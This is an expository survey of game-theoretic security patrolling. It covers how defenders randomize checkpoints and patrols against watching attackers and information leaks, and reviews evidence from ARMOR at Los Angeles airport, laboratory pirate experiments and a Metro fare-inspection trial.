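*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) points out that the Stackelberg model fits only an attacker who carries out surveillance. Some defences, such as plainclothes police, are hard to watch. If the adversary cannot learn the defender's odds, the two sides are in effect moving at the same time, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium. In the two-row commitment game, the leader should play the first row two thirds of the time if the follower can see the odds, and every time if the follower cannot.

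Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, prove that many security games avoid this dilemma, because any Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. In these games, a guard at a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. If a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could add coverage to all of the attacker's favourite targets and still keep them its favourites. The attacker would then choose among the same targets, each better guarded, so the original strategy could not have been the best commitment.

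The last step requires the defender to adjust the coverage of each target separately. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore assume that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Airport checkpoints satisfy this condition because each covers a single road, but air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong without the condition. A single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker has no interest in 3 and 4. If the attacker chooses target 1, the defender gets 10 when it is guarded and 9 when it is not. If the attacker chooses target 2, the defender gets −2 when it is guarded and −3 when it is not. A guard deters attacks on target 1 more strongly than attacks on target 2. If the attacker can observe the odds of coverage, the defender covers the first pair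 half the time, the most it can without making the attacker switch to target 2, and gets 9.5. If the attacker cannot observe the odds, the defender has no reason to guard 3 and 4, so it always covers the first pair. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

Such cases seem to be rare. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With groups of two or three targets and a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and in none once the defender had enough groups to choose from.

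Exceptions were common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once. Suppose the defender loses 11 if a particular target is attacked without a guard and 10 if it is attacked with one. Guarding that target is worthwhile if the attacker sees the guard and attacks elsewhere. If the attacker cannot see the guard, guarding the target reduces the loss by only 1, and the guard is more useful at another target that the attacker will also hit.

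In the two-target game against type X, the strategy *c* = 0.2 works whether or not X watches, and it holds X's best payoff to 0.8. The defender still does better when X watches. It loses about 0.2 if X sees it commit to a coverage slightly above 0.2, but 0.75 in the Nash equilibrium, where X attacks A a quarter of the time, as in the earlier example of no-regret learning.

Korzhyk and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can "safely" play the Stackelberg strategy. This conclusion assumes that an attacker who is not watching plays its own equilibrium strategy. To arrive at one quarter, X would have to know the defender's losses, and they concede that this is hard to justify in practice. If X simply attacks A, the defender loses 2.4. A defender who is sure that X cannot watch can use the maximin patrol to limit its loss to the same 0.75, whatever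 X believes.

### A handful of observations

An attacker might watch the airport's checkpoints for 20 days and strike a week later. An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, use this example to introduce an attacker who learns from a limited sample. In the simplest version of their model, the attacker starts as if it had already seen each of the defender's *N* pure strategies *w* times. It then makes τ real observations. If *o* of them show a particular pure strategy, the attacker believes that the defender uses that strategy with probability

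(*w* + *o*) / (*wN* + τ).

More observations can make the attacker worse off. Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to both sides, and *w* = 1. After one observation, the attacker goes to whichever target it saw unguarded. The defender's best strategy is to guard each about half the time, and it loses about 0.50. After two observations, the attacker may have seen the guard once at each target. It then thinks they are equally well protected and attacks the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target 61 per cent of the time, which cuts its loss to about 0.47. But if the attacker knows the true odds, it attacks the other target and the defender loses 0.60.

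The gains were much larger in random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. Against an attacker with five observations, the ordinary Stackelberg strategy earned 35.9 less than the best strategy. Wrongly planning for ten observations reduced the defender's earnings by only 8.2, and planning for a single observation reduced them by 23.4. However, the attackers initially believed that the defender guards every target equally, and with *w* = 11 this belief had as much weight as 55 observations, so five real observations could hardly change it. Most of the gain probably came from knowing about this mistaken belief, since the gain was smaller when the attacker began with a better guess. A defender who cannot model the attacker's payoffs is unlikely to know the attacker's prior beliefs.

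A sequel by An, Brown and colleagues, *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, lets the attacker decide how long to continue costly surveillance.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that the defender can often ignore the issue. Their attacker takes the frequencies it has seen at face value. If the game is zero-sum, with payoffs between −1 and 1, a defender who plans for a perfectly informed attacker gives up at most an amount of order

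√(ln(*mdk*) / *k*),

where *m* is the number of guards, *d* the most targets that one guard can cover and *k* the number of observations. The number of targets does not matter. In a zero-sum game, the standard strategy guarantees its value whatever the attacker believes, and a large sample leaves the defender little room to mislead the attacker into doing worse. The guarantee is useless if the guards can cover an enormous number of targets at once. With ten observations, that means more than 90,000.

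Blum and colleagues also show that the result fails when the game is not zero-sum, as the two-target game against X illustrates. Suppose X watches for 20 days and attacks A if it has seen a guard there on fewer than four of them. At *c* = 0.2 this happens by chance 41 per cent of the time, and the defender loses 1.11 on average instead of 0.2. An even patrol would lose 0.50, and the best choice against this attacker, *c* of about 0.37, loses 0.42. As with uncertain payoffs, the defender has to set *c* well above the point at which X switches targets. Against type Y, for whom the game is zero-sum, the usual *c* = 0.75 still loses exactly 0.75.

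### Seeing part of today's patrol

Randomizing is pointless if the adversary sees the day's full draw before it acts. A more realistic threat is that it sees part of the draw. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) notes that most Stackelberg models, including those behind deployed systems, ignore this possibility. The damage from a partial leak depends on which targets have guards on the same day. Solving the game determines how often each target has a guard, but usually not which targets are guarded together, because payoffs in a security game depend only on the coverage probabilities.

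Suppose two guards protect four equally valuable targets, each with a coverage probability of 1/2. The defender could toss a coin to decide whether to guard targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. It could also choose at random among all six possible pairs, which still covers each target half the time. An attacker who sees nothing succeeds half the time against either method. An attacker who knows the method and checks target 1 first always succeeds against the coin toss, because that check reveals where both guards are, but succeeds only five times in six against the random choice among six pairs.

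| | Two fixed pairs | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of each target | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 2.58 |
| Success of an attacker who sees nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Success if it sees target 1 and can then attack any target | 1 | 5/6 |
| Success if it sees target 1 but has to attack another target | 1 | 1/2 |
| Success if it waits for a day when target 1 has a guard, then attacks another target | 1 | 2/3 |

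With fixed pairs, an adversary who observes one target can infer where both guards are. With all six pairs, if the adversary sees a guard at target 1, the other guard is equally likely to be at any of the remaining three targets, so each of those is unguarded with probability 2/3.

Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, call this problem the "curse of correlation" and prove that no defender can escape it completely. If all the guards are in use, a guard at one target leaves fewer for the rest, so the sight of that guard must change the odds somewhere else. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if target *i* has a guard and 0 if not. For any target *k* that has a guard on some days but not all,

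Σ over *i* ≠ *k* of *H*(*X*ᵢ | *X*ₖ) < Σ over *i* ≠ *k* of *H*(*X*ᵢ),

where the left-hand side is the average uncertainty that remains after the attacker has seen target *k*. In the example, the uncertainty about the other three targets starts at 3 bits. It falls to zero with the fixed pairs and to 2.75 bits with all six.

Moving patrols are especially exposed to observation, because a ranger's morning position limits where they can be in the afternoon. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, two rangers protect four areas across morning, noon and afternoon, and a standard method achieves the desired coverage by mixing only three patrol plans. With this mix, a poacher who checks one area in the morning can always identify an area that will be empty in the afternoon. Standard algorithms mix few plans because this makes the calculation easier.

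### Keeping the coverage and maximizing entropy

Xu and colleagues object to modelling the leak and solving the resulting game because the defender rarely knows which target the attacker can see. Finding the best strategy is also NP-hard, even in a zero-sum game with one leaking target and no restrictions on where guards can go.

In the four-target example, a wrong guess about the leak can help the attacker. A defender who knows that the attacker will see target 1 should always keep one guard there and move the other at random among the remaining three. The attacker then succeeds with probability 2/3 instead of 5/6. If the attacker in fact sees nothing, this patrol raises the attacker's chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3, so an attacker would gain by spreading a false rumour that it was watching target 1. If the attacker sees target 2 instead, it always succeeds, because it can attack target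 2 when that is open and target 3 or 4 when it is not.

Xu and colleagues instead solve the ordinary game as if nothing leaked and keep its coverage probabilities, *x*ᵢ. Among all the distributions that produce this coverage, they choose the one with the most entropy. If *p*(*S*) is the probability of guarding the set of targets *S*, the program is

maximize −Σ *p*(*S*) log *p*(*S*)

subject to Σ over sets *S* that contain *i* of *p*(*S*) = *x*ᵢ for every target *i*,

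with probabilities that are non-negative and add up to 1. In the four-target example, the answer is the even mixture of all six pairs.

This combines the two approaches. The payoffs come from a model of the adversary and determine the coverage. The defender uses entropy only to choose what the model leaves open, because nobody has modelled the leak. Policy randomization usually gives up some reward to gain randomness, but here the extra randomness doesn't change the defender's payoff when there is no leak. It may be harder to put into practice, because an organization has to carry out far more patrol plans than the few ASAP was designed for.

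Finding the distribution is difficult because there can be exponentially many sets *S*. The solution generally has a simple form, in which each target has a weight αᵢ and *p*(*S*) is proportional to the product of the weights in *S*. The defender therefore needs no list of probabilities. It can draw a patrol directly if it can calculate

*C*(α) = Σ over sets *S* of the product of αᵢ over *i* in *S*.

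Xu and colleagues show that this sum can be calculated efficiently exactly when the patrols can be drawn efficiently. For patrols that move through space and time, they prove the problem is #P-hard, even with only two time steps. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so a fast general method is very unlikely.

They give fast methods for two special cases. The first is a small, fixed number of patrollers, for which the algorithm can build up the sum one time step at a time. With two patrollers, it stores the total weight of all patrols that end with one patroller in area *i* and the other in area *j*. To extend these patrols by a step, it adds the totals for every pair of areas from which the patrollers could have come and multiplies the result by the weights of the new areas. The second case is air marshals on round trips.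 Different pairings of outbound and return flights can cover the same set of flights, so a simple count would include some sets more than once. To avoid this, the algorithm sorts the flights by time and counts only pairings that do not cross.

For other games, Xu and colleagues offer a heuristic called CARD, which preserves the coverage exactly but does not guarantee maximum entropy:

1. It gives every target a random score and finds the pure strategy with the highest total.
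2. Treating coverage vectors as points in space, it draws a line from this pure strategy through the desired coverage and follows it to the edge of what the guards can achieve. The desired coverage is a mixture of the pure strategy and the point on the edge.
3. It breaks down the point on the edge in the same way, until only pure strategies are left.

The defender then draws one of these pure strategies according to its share in the mixture. Since the scores are random, each run produces a different mixture.

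In zero-sum games with 20 targets and six guards, a strategy tailored to the leak narrowly beat both entropy methods when the defender knew exactly which target leaked. It did worse than both when the defender's beliefs about the leak were inaccurate or the attacker had faked a leak. It could handle no more than about 30 targets, while the entropy methods solved games with 300 within two minutes.

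Xu and colleagues then tested two patrollers moving among nine areas. The attacker saw some of the areas at the first time step and attacked at the last. With nine time steps, the entropy methods kept the attacker's payoff close to what it would have been without a leak, even when the attacker saw six of the nine areas. The standard method did worse as the attacker saw more areas. In games with 100 flights, the standard method used 53 different schedules on average and CARD used 2,199. The maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 different schedules in 100,000 draws.

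These results are for attackers who watched areas chosen at random, whereas a careful attacker would watch the most revealing ones. The games were also all zero-sum, so a leak could only hurt the defender. Xu and colleagues note that in other games, letting the attacker see something can sometimes help the defender.

### Watching a patrol come and go

Some intruders can follow a patrol continuously. In *Adversarial patrolling games* (2012), Vorobeychik, An and Tambe study attackers who see where the defender is now and work out where it is likely to go next, much like the adversary in policy randomization. A common defence is to move according to a Markov chain, in which the next location depends by chance on the current one. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from *i* to *j*, and πᵢ the long-run share of visits to *i*. The chain's entropy rate is

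−Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log *p*ᵢⱼ,

the average uncertainty about the next move. George, Jafarpour and Bullo designed patrols that maximize it for given visit shares.

The entropy rate is a "global" measure, as *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (2020) puts it, while an intruder hiding near one building cares only about return times. Duan, George and Bullo (2018), in *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance*, therefore maximize

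*J* = Σᵢ πᵢ *H*(*T*ᵢ),

where *T*ᵢ is the time between visits to location *i*. If every move takes one unit of time, *J* is at least the entropy rate and at most *n* times as large, where *n* is the number of locations.

If the patrol can reach any location in one move, the best chain draws each location independently with probability πᵢ. The chance that the patrol appears next at location i is then πᵢ however long the intruder has waited, so the intruder learns nothing by waiting. Unpredictable return times are valuable mainly against quick attacks. With four locations that have equal shares and an attack that takes three units of time, a patrol that follows a fixed circuit never catches an intruder who starts as it leaves, while the random patrol catches 58 per cent of such intruders. If the attack takes four units, the circuit always catches the intruder and the random patrol does so only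 68 per cent of the time.

On restricted maps, the two kinds of entropy lead to different patrols. Duan and colleagues compared three chains on a ring of eight locations, measuring entropy with natural logarithms.

| Chain designed for | Return-time entropy | Entropy rate | Average time to reach a random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return-time entropy | 2.49 | 0.87 | 10.0 |
| Highest entropy rate | 2.35 | 0.99 | 19.5 |
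| Fastest travel | 1.96 | 0.46 | 6.2 |

The patrol with the highest entropy rate is the hardest to predict one move ahead, but it takes almost twice as long as the first to get around. Duan and colleagues simulated an intruder who learns the distribution of return times at one location and picks the best moment to strike after the patrol leaves. On a four-by-four grid, the patrol with the highest return-time entropy caught this intruder more often than the other patrols did when attacks were short or moderately long. On a map of 12 San Francisco locations, with visit shares based on recorded crimes, it caught the intruder more often than the fastest patrol did when attacks were fairly short.

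Duan and colleagues treat their chain as a heuristic against this intruder and leave open which chain would be best. Finding their chain is also harder than maximizing the entropy rate, which is a convex problem. Their search reached slightly different answers from different starting points, which suggests that the return-time problem is not convex.

An attacker can also learn about the defences by running into them. Ling, Černý and colleagues (2025) study intruders in a computer network who change their route in response to each defence they meet. Planning the best attack is related to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler decides which of several slot machines to play next. Ling and colleagues show that a defence designed for attackers who stick to one route can do arbitrarily worse against these intruders than one that accounts for their changes of route.

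## Tests of modelled strategies against uniform randomization

A defender who doubts its model of the adversary can use the model anyway or patrol at random. Researchers have compared these options in calculations, in experiments with paid volunteers and on real patrols, and the modelled strategies have usually done better. In most of the comparisons, however, the defender had the right payoffs, so they provide little evidence about how a wrong model would perform.

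### Calculations for Los Angeles airport

The program ARMOR ("Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes") applies DOBSS at Los Angeles airport. Police began using it for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols of the terminals that November. It sets up a new Bayesian Stackelberg game for each time slot. The payoffs depend on the type of adversary, the damage it could do by entering on a particular road, and the chance that a checkpoint there would catch it, which is lower when traffic is heavy. The game is not zero-sum, because even an attacker who is caught may benefit from the publicity. In the largest game, which is for the dog patrols, the police have 784 possible assignments and each type of adversary has eight possible actions.

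Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's strategies with a uniform strategy that makes every assignment equally likely. The real number of adversary types is confidential, so they used two types for the checkpoint comparisons. With one checkpoint and a 90 per cent chance of facing the second type, the police's expected payoff was −1.72 under ARMOR's strategy and −2.11 under the uniform one. ARMOR's strategy was better for every mixture of the two types. With two or three checkpoints, the second type preferred not to attack, so the strategies did equally well when only that type was present.

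In the dog patrols, three dogs scheduled by the game did better than six assigned uniformly. On the Friday of the test week, the expected payoff was −1.47 with six dogs assigned uniformly, 1.37 with three scheduled by the game, and 4.50 with six scheduled by the game.

DOBSS finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the modelled adversaries, and the comparison measures expected payoff against those same adversaries, so the uniform strategy could not have scored higher. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it depends on payoffs that experts had to estimate, so the result does not show that ARMOR doubled the value of a dog. Pita and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they describe ARMOR's schedules as optimal "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

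ARMOR's strategy hardly changed when the probabilities of the two types were varied, as long as each was at least 10 per cent. That is only partly reassuring, because the best strategy in the two-target game also stays the same over a wide range of probabilities before it changes suddenly.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) tested how sensitive the strategy was to the payoffs by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This was a mild test, because it left the attackers' payoffs alone and raised all the losses in the same proportion. In the two-target game, the same change would multiply the expected loss from every strategy by four, so the best strategy would stay the same. An error in what the attacker wants,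 or in which target matters most, could make the strategy much worse. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily.

Real checkpoint records give only limited evidence of how far ARMOR's schedules differ from uniform ones. Pita and colleagues list the percentage of the time that police used each of five checkpoints during one shift over two weeks. The percentages correspond to 21 placements a week, divided 7, 1, 7, 0 and 6 in the first week and 4, 5, 5, 3 and 4 in the second. Pita and colleagues conclude that the police were not using the checkpoints uniformly, but totals at least this uneven would occur about 15 per cent of the time if the police had made all 42 placements independently and with equal probabilities.

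### Robbing pirates in the laboratory

In the study that introduced COBRA, Pita and colleagues tested strategies on people instead of modelled attackers. In each game, three pirates guarded eight doors, which stood for the airport's eight terminals, and the subject chose a door to rob. The 218 subjects, most of them engineering students at the University of Southern California, played 2,960 games in total. Each subject started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents for every point.

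The screen showed what each door was worth to the subject and to the pirates, with and without a guard. One group of subjects chose a door without observing the pirates. A second group first saw five random draws of the pirates' positions, a third saw 20, and a fourth learned the exact probability of a guard at each door. Of the four sets of payoffs, one was zero-sum, and the researchers designed the other three so that a subject who strayed slightly from the predicted choice could do the pirates a lot of harm.

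The first set shows how DOBSS can produce a poor result for the pirates. Its strategy makes six of the eight doors worth about 1.4 points each to the subject, and DOBSS assumes that the subject will pick the one best for the pirates. That door gives the pirates 0.38 on average, while the worst of the six gives them −4.56. The table shows what four strategies would earn in this game. The COBRA strategy allows for choices within 2.5 points of the best and puts a weight of 0.37 on the subject's initial belief that all doors are equally well guarded.

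| Strategy | Pirates' payoff against a perfectly rational subject | Pirates' payoff if the subject picks the worst door for them |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 0.38 | −5.00 |
| COBRA | −0.30 | −5.00 |
| Maximin | −1.00 | −1.62 |
| Uniform | −2.50 | −3.63 |

When subjects knew the exact odds, the pirates averaged −2.19 with DOBSS. Only one subject in eight chose a door that was as good for the pirates as DOBSS had predicted. Maximin was better than DOBSS, since it cannot average less than −1.62 whatever people choose. With COBRA the pirates averaged −0.33, almost exactly COBRA's prediction.

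This version of COBRA did significantly better than every other strategy, including the uniform one, in the first two sets of payoffs whenever subjects had some information about the odds. In the third set, DOBSS did best when subjects knew the odds, although a COBRA strategy with a different weight later scored −1.35 against its −1.50. In the fourth, a zero-sum game, DOBSS and maximin give the same strategy, which COBRA beat when subjects had seen five draws but lost to when they had seen 20 or knew the odds.

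DOBSS, ARMOR's method, still seems to have been better than no model, even though its model of how people choose was wrong. According to Taylor and colleagues, it earned more than the uniform strategy in every condition of the pirate experiments, often by a large margin. However, it sometimes lost to maximin, which uses only the pirates' own payoffs.

When subjects had no information about the odds that each door was guarded, the pirates could do better by hardly randomizing. With the second set of payoffs, COBRA placed the pirates permanently at the three doors that subjects valued most. Their average payoff was 0.70, compared with −1.46 for a version that ignored the subjects' initial belief. The strategy worked because these subjects chose as if all doors were equally well guarded. But the pirates would have lost 10 points if a subject had chosen door 2, and anyone who had watched for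 even a day would have known that door 2 was unguarded.

Pita and colleagues also measured how random the best strategies were by applying the entropy formula to the eight door probabilities, which add up to 3 because there are three pirates. A uniform strategy scores 4.25. Among the versions of COBRA they tried on subjects who knew the odds, those scoring between 2.5 and 2.85 did best in the games that were not zero-sum, and those below 2.4 did worse. Pita and colleagues suggest that people may find highly random strategies hard to evaluate and so make choices that are difficult to predict. The comparison includes no strategy designed to maximize entropy.

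### Models of how people choose

Pita (2012), in *The Human Element*, compared quantal response, which models people's mistakes, with MATCH, which limits the damage from those mistakes. The game was similar, with eight gates and three guards. The 363 subjects, recruited online, all knew the exact odds and played 8,823 games with 104 sets of payoffs. Pita discarded the results of anyone who failed to choose an obviously best gate in two extra games.

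The first four sets of payoffs came from earlier research. MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in two of them, with no significant difference in the other two. MATCH beat DOBSS in all four. For the remaining comparisons, Pita generated 1,000 sets and selected 100 to cover the range from games where MATCH and quantal response produce similar strategies to games where their strategies differ greatly.

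| Result in the 100 new games | All games | Quantal response fitted people's choices poorly | No significant misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH significantly better | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| Quantal response significantly better | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Quantal response described people's choices poorly in 83 of the 100 games. One possible reason was that Pita had used the same value of λ, 0.75, in every game, so Pita took 15 of the games that MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each from the subjects' choices. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that a value measured in one setting may be useless in another. With the new values, quantal response still fitted poorly in all 15 games. MATCH was still significantly better in eight of them, and there was no significant difference in the other seven.

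Choosing the 15 games from those MATCH had won gave it an advantage, because some of its original wins may have been partly luck. Even so, quantal response had data from people playing the same game, which few defenders would have, while MATCH used β = 1 throughout, without tuning. The results favour limiting the damage from mistakes over predicting them, at least when the prediction is as rough as this one. They do not show how either method compares with uniform randomization, which Pita did not include.

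In all these experiments, the defender knew exactly what the subjects wanted, because the researchers had set the payoffs. The defender did not know how well the subjects would reason or how they would interpret what they saw. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about attackers with unknown goals. Test subjects may also reason differently from real attackers. In a related study, Pita and colleagues measured subjects' psychopathy, because earlier research had linked it to violent crime.

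### Fare inspections in Los Angeles

*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial on the Los Angeles Metro that compared game-theoretic schedules with uniform random ones on real patrols. Pairs of officers checked tickets on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations, over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. On 11 days they followed game-theoretic schedules, and on the other ten they followed schedules that made every available next move equally likely. Nobody told the officers which kind of schedule they had. If an incident delayed them, a smartphone gave them a new schedule starting from where they were.

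| Average per 30 minutes | Game schedules | Uniform schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Total captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers caught 63 per cent more fare evaders with the game schedules than with the uniform ones. They could ask for a new schedule if they thought their next stop would be a waste of time, and they did so on eight of the ten days with uniform schedules but never with the game schedules. The game schedules therefore outperformed a uniform strategy that had some help from the officers' judgement.

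The last row of the table, calculated from the others, shows that the gain came from checking more passengers. Officers caught almost the same proportion of those they checked under both schedules, but the game schedules let them check 59 per cent more people. Unlike the uniform schedules, the game schedules used ridership figures to send officers to busy trains and stations.

The trial is good evidence for using what the defender knows about its own targets, but not for modelling the adversary's motives, because the game was zero-sum and its solution was also the maximin strategy. Delle Fave and colleagues describe the trial as a test of maximin, because passengers had too little time to learn the odds and respond to them.

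They also ask whether officers could have done as well by going to the busiest places every day. They had no time to test this, and the sheriff's department had advised against further tests of fixed schedules. Such a schedule might have worked well for three weeks, but regular fare evaders would eventually have learned to avoid the officers.

The differences were statistically significant when Delle Fave and colleagues treated each half-hour as a separate observation. They argue this is reasonable because officers met different passengers in each one. But half-hours on the same day shared officers and conditions, so the evidence is weaker than 54 independent half-hours would provide.

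### Ports and wildlife parks

The US Coast Guard has used a game-based system called PROTECT to randomize patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011 and in New York since February 2012. According to *Physical security to cybersecurity* (2015), it later spread to other ports, including Houston and Los Angeles/Long Beach. Pita notes that PROTECT, unlike the other systems in use at the time, allows for attackers who do not reason perfectly. Its spread suggests that the Coast Guard finds the schedules practical, but does not show whether they protect ports better than uniformly random patrols would, since nobody knows how many attacks either would have stopped.

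Poaching is common enough to provide more data. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park tested a game-based system called PAWS in April 2014. More recent work combines such games with predictions of where poachers will set snares. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that patrols detect 30 per cent more snares on average if the plan accounts for how uncertain each prediction is. The method extends an earlier game model that did not include this uncertainty. The gain is therefore a reason to include uncertainty in the model, but it does not show how much either model would improve on patrolling at random.

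### Why real attacks are hard to learn from

In *Security Games in the Field*, Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues tested a system that schedules transit patrols against fare evasion, terrorism and crime. Officers can catch several fare evaders in half an hour, but a trial could last for years without a terrorist attack, and a single attack would be weak evidence of the schedule's quality.

Successful deterrence makes security strategies harder to test because it leaves no record. Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring it would require knowing how many attacks would have occurred under weaker security. A fall in arrests could mean that fewer people are trying or that more are getting through. The same is true of fare evasion over longer periods, since a patrol schedule that persuaded everyone to buy a ticket would catch no one. Delle Fave and colleagues suggest a year-long trial to see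 how passengers react, but acknowledge that security agencies usually dislike long experiments.

The record at Los Angeles airport illustrates these difficulties. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call these results encouraging but not conclusive. The figures would be more informative alongside the number of cars the officers searched and the number of weapons they found before ARMOR, but the airport treats arrest statistics as sensitive. Finding a gun in a car also does not show that the driver was planning an attack.

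A comparison with the years before ARMOR would not isolate the value of the game model either. Taylor and colleagues report that the police used to run a single checkpoint, which stayed in one place all day and moved from day to day in a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. With ARMOR, they began moving checkpoints during the day, and a larger budget allowed them to run several at once. Any improvement could have come from the extra checkpoints, the more frequent moves or randomization of any kind. To find out what the model added, the police would have had to alternate between ARMOR and a uniform schedule with the same number of checkpoints. Taylor and colleagues consider switching such a system on and off impractical at best and unethical at worst.

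The remaining evidence is expert opinion. Airport police chiefs praised ARMOR, Israeli transport security specialists judged it a key part of the airport's defences, and the police rarely felt the need to change its schedules. Experts can notice an obvious flaw in a schedule, such as a road that never has a checkpoint, but they cannot tell by looking at it whether the probabilities used to generate it are better than equal ones.

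### How to test a wrong model

Simulations provide the most direct evidence about the effect of wrong payoffs. In simulations by Klíma and colleagues and by Kiekintveld and colleagues, a defender with a poor enough model did worse than one who treated every target alike.

These studies used uniform strategies, which maximize entropy only when the defender has no other duties to perform. None of the experiments above compares policy randomization, with its reward threshold, to a game solution based on wrong payoffs. A fair test would need several features:

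- The planners receive only estimates of the attackers' payoffs. The researchers control the errors, from small inaccuracies to a wrong ranking of the targets or a missing type of attack.
- The defender also has an ordinary task, and every strategy has to earn the same minimum reward from it. Otherwise one strategy could look safer simply because it neglected the task.
- The strategies include maximin as well as policy randomization, the Bayesian solution and the uniform policy where it meets the threshold. The transit trial shows how easily one can mistake the benefit of knowing one's own targets for the benefit of modelling the adversary.
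- The attackers include both ambushers, who try to meet the patrol, and evaders, who try to avoid it.
- The researchers choose the games before seeing any results, and score each strategy by the attackers' true payoffs.

The pirate game could be adapted for this by giving the pirates wrong information about what subjects want. Under the first set of payoffs, if small errors made subjects equally likely to choose any of the six doors that DOBSS treats as tied, the pirates would average about −1.0, well above the −2.5 they would get with a uniform strategy against a perfectly rational subject. Large errors could reverse the order. DOBSS never guards door 1, because subjects gain only 1 point by robbing it. If subjects actually wanted what was behind it most, the pirates would get −5 with DOBSS, −2.75 with a uniform strategy and −1.62 with maximin.
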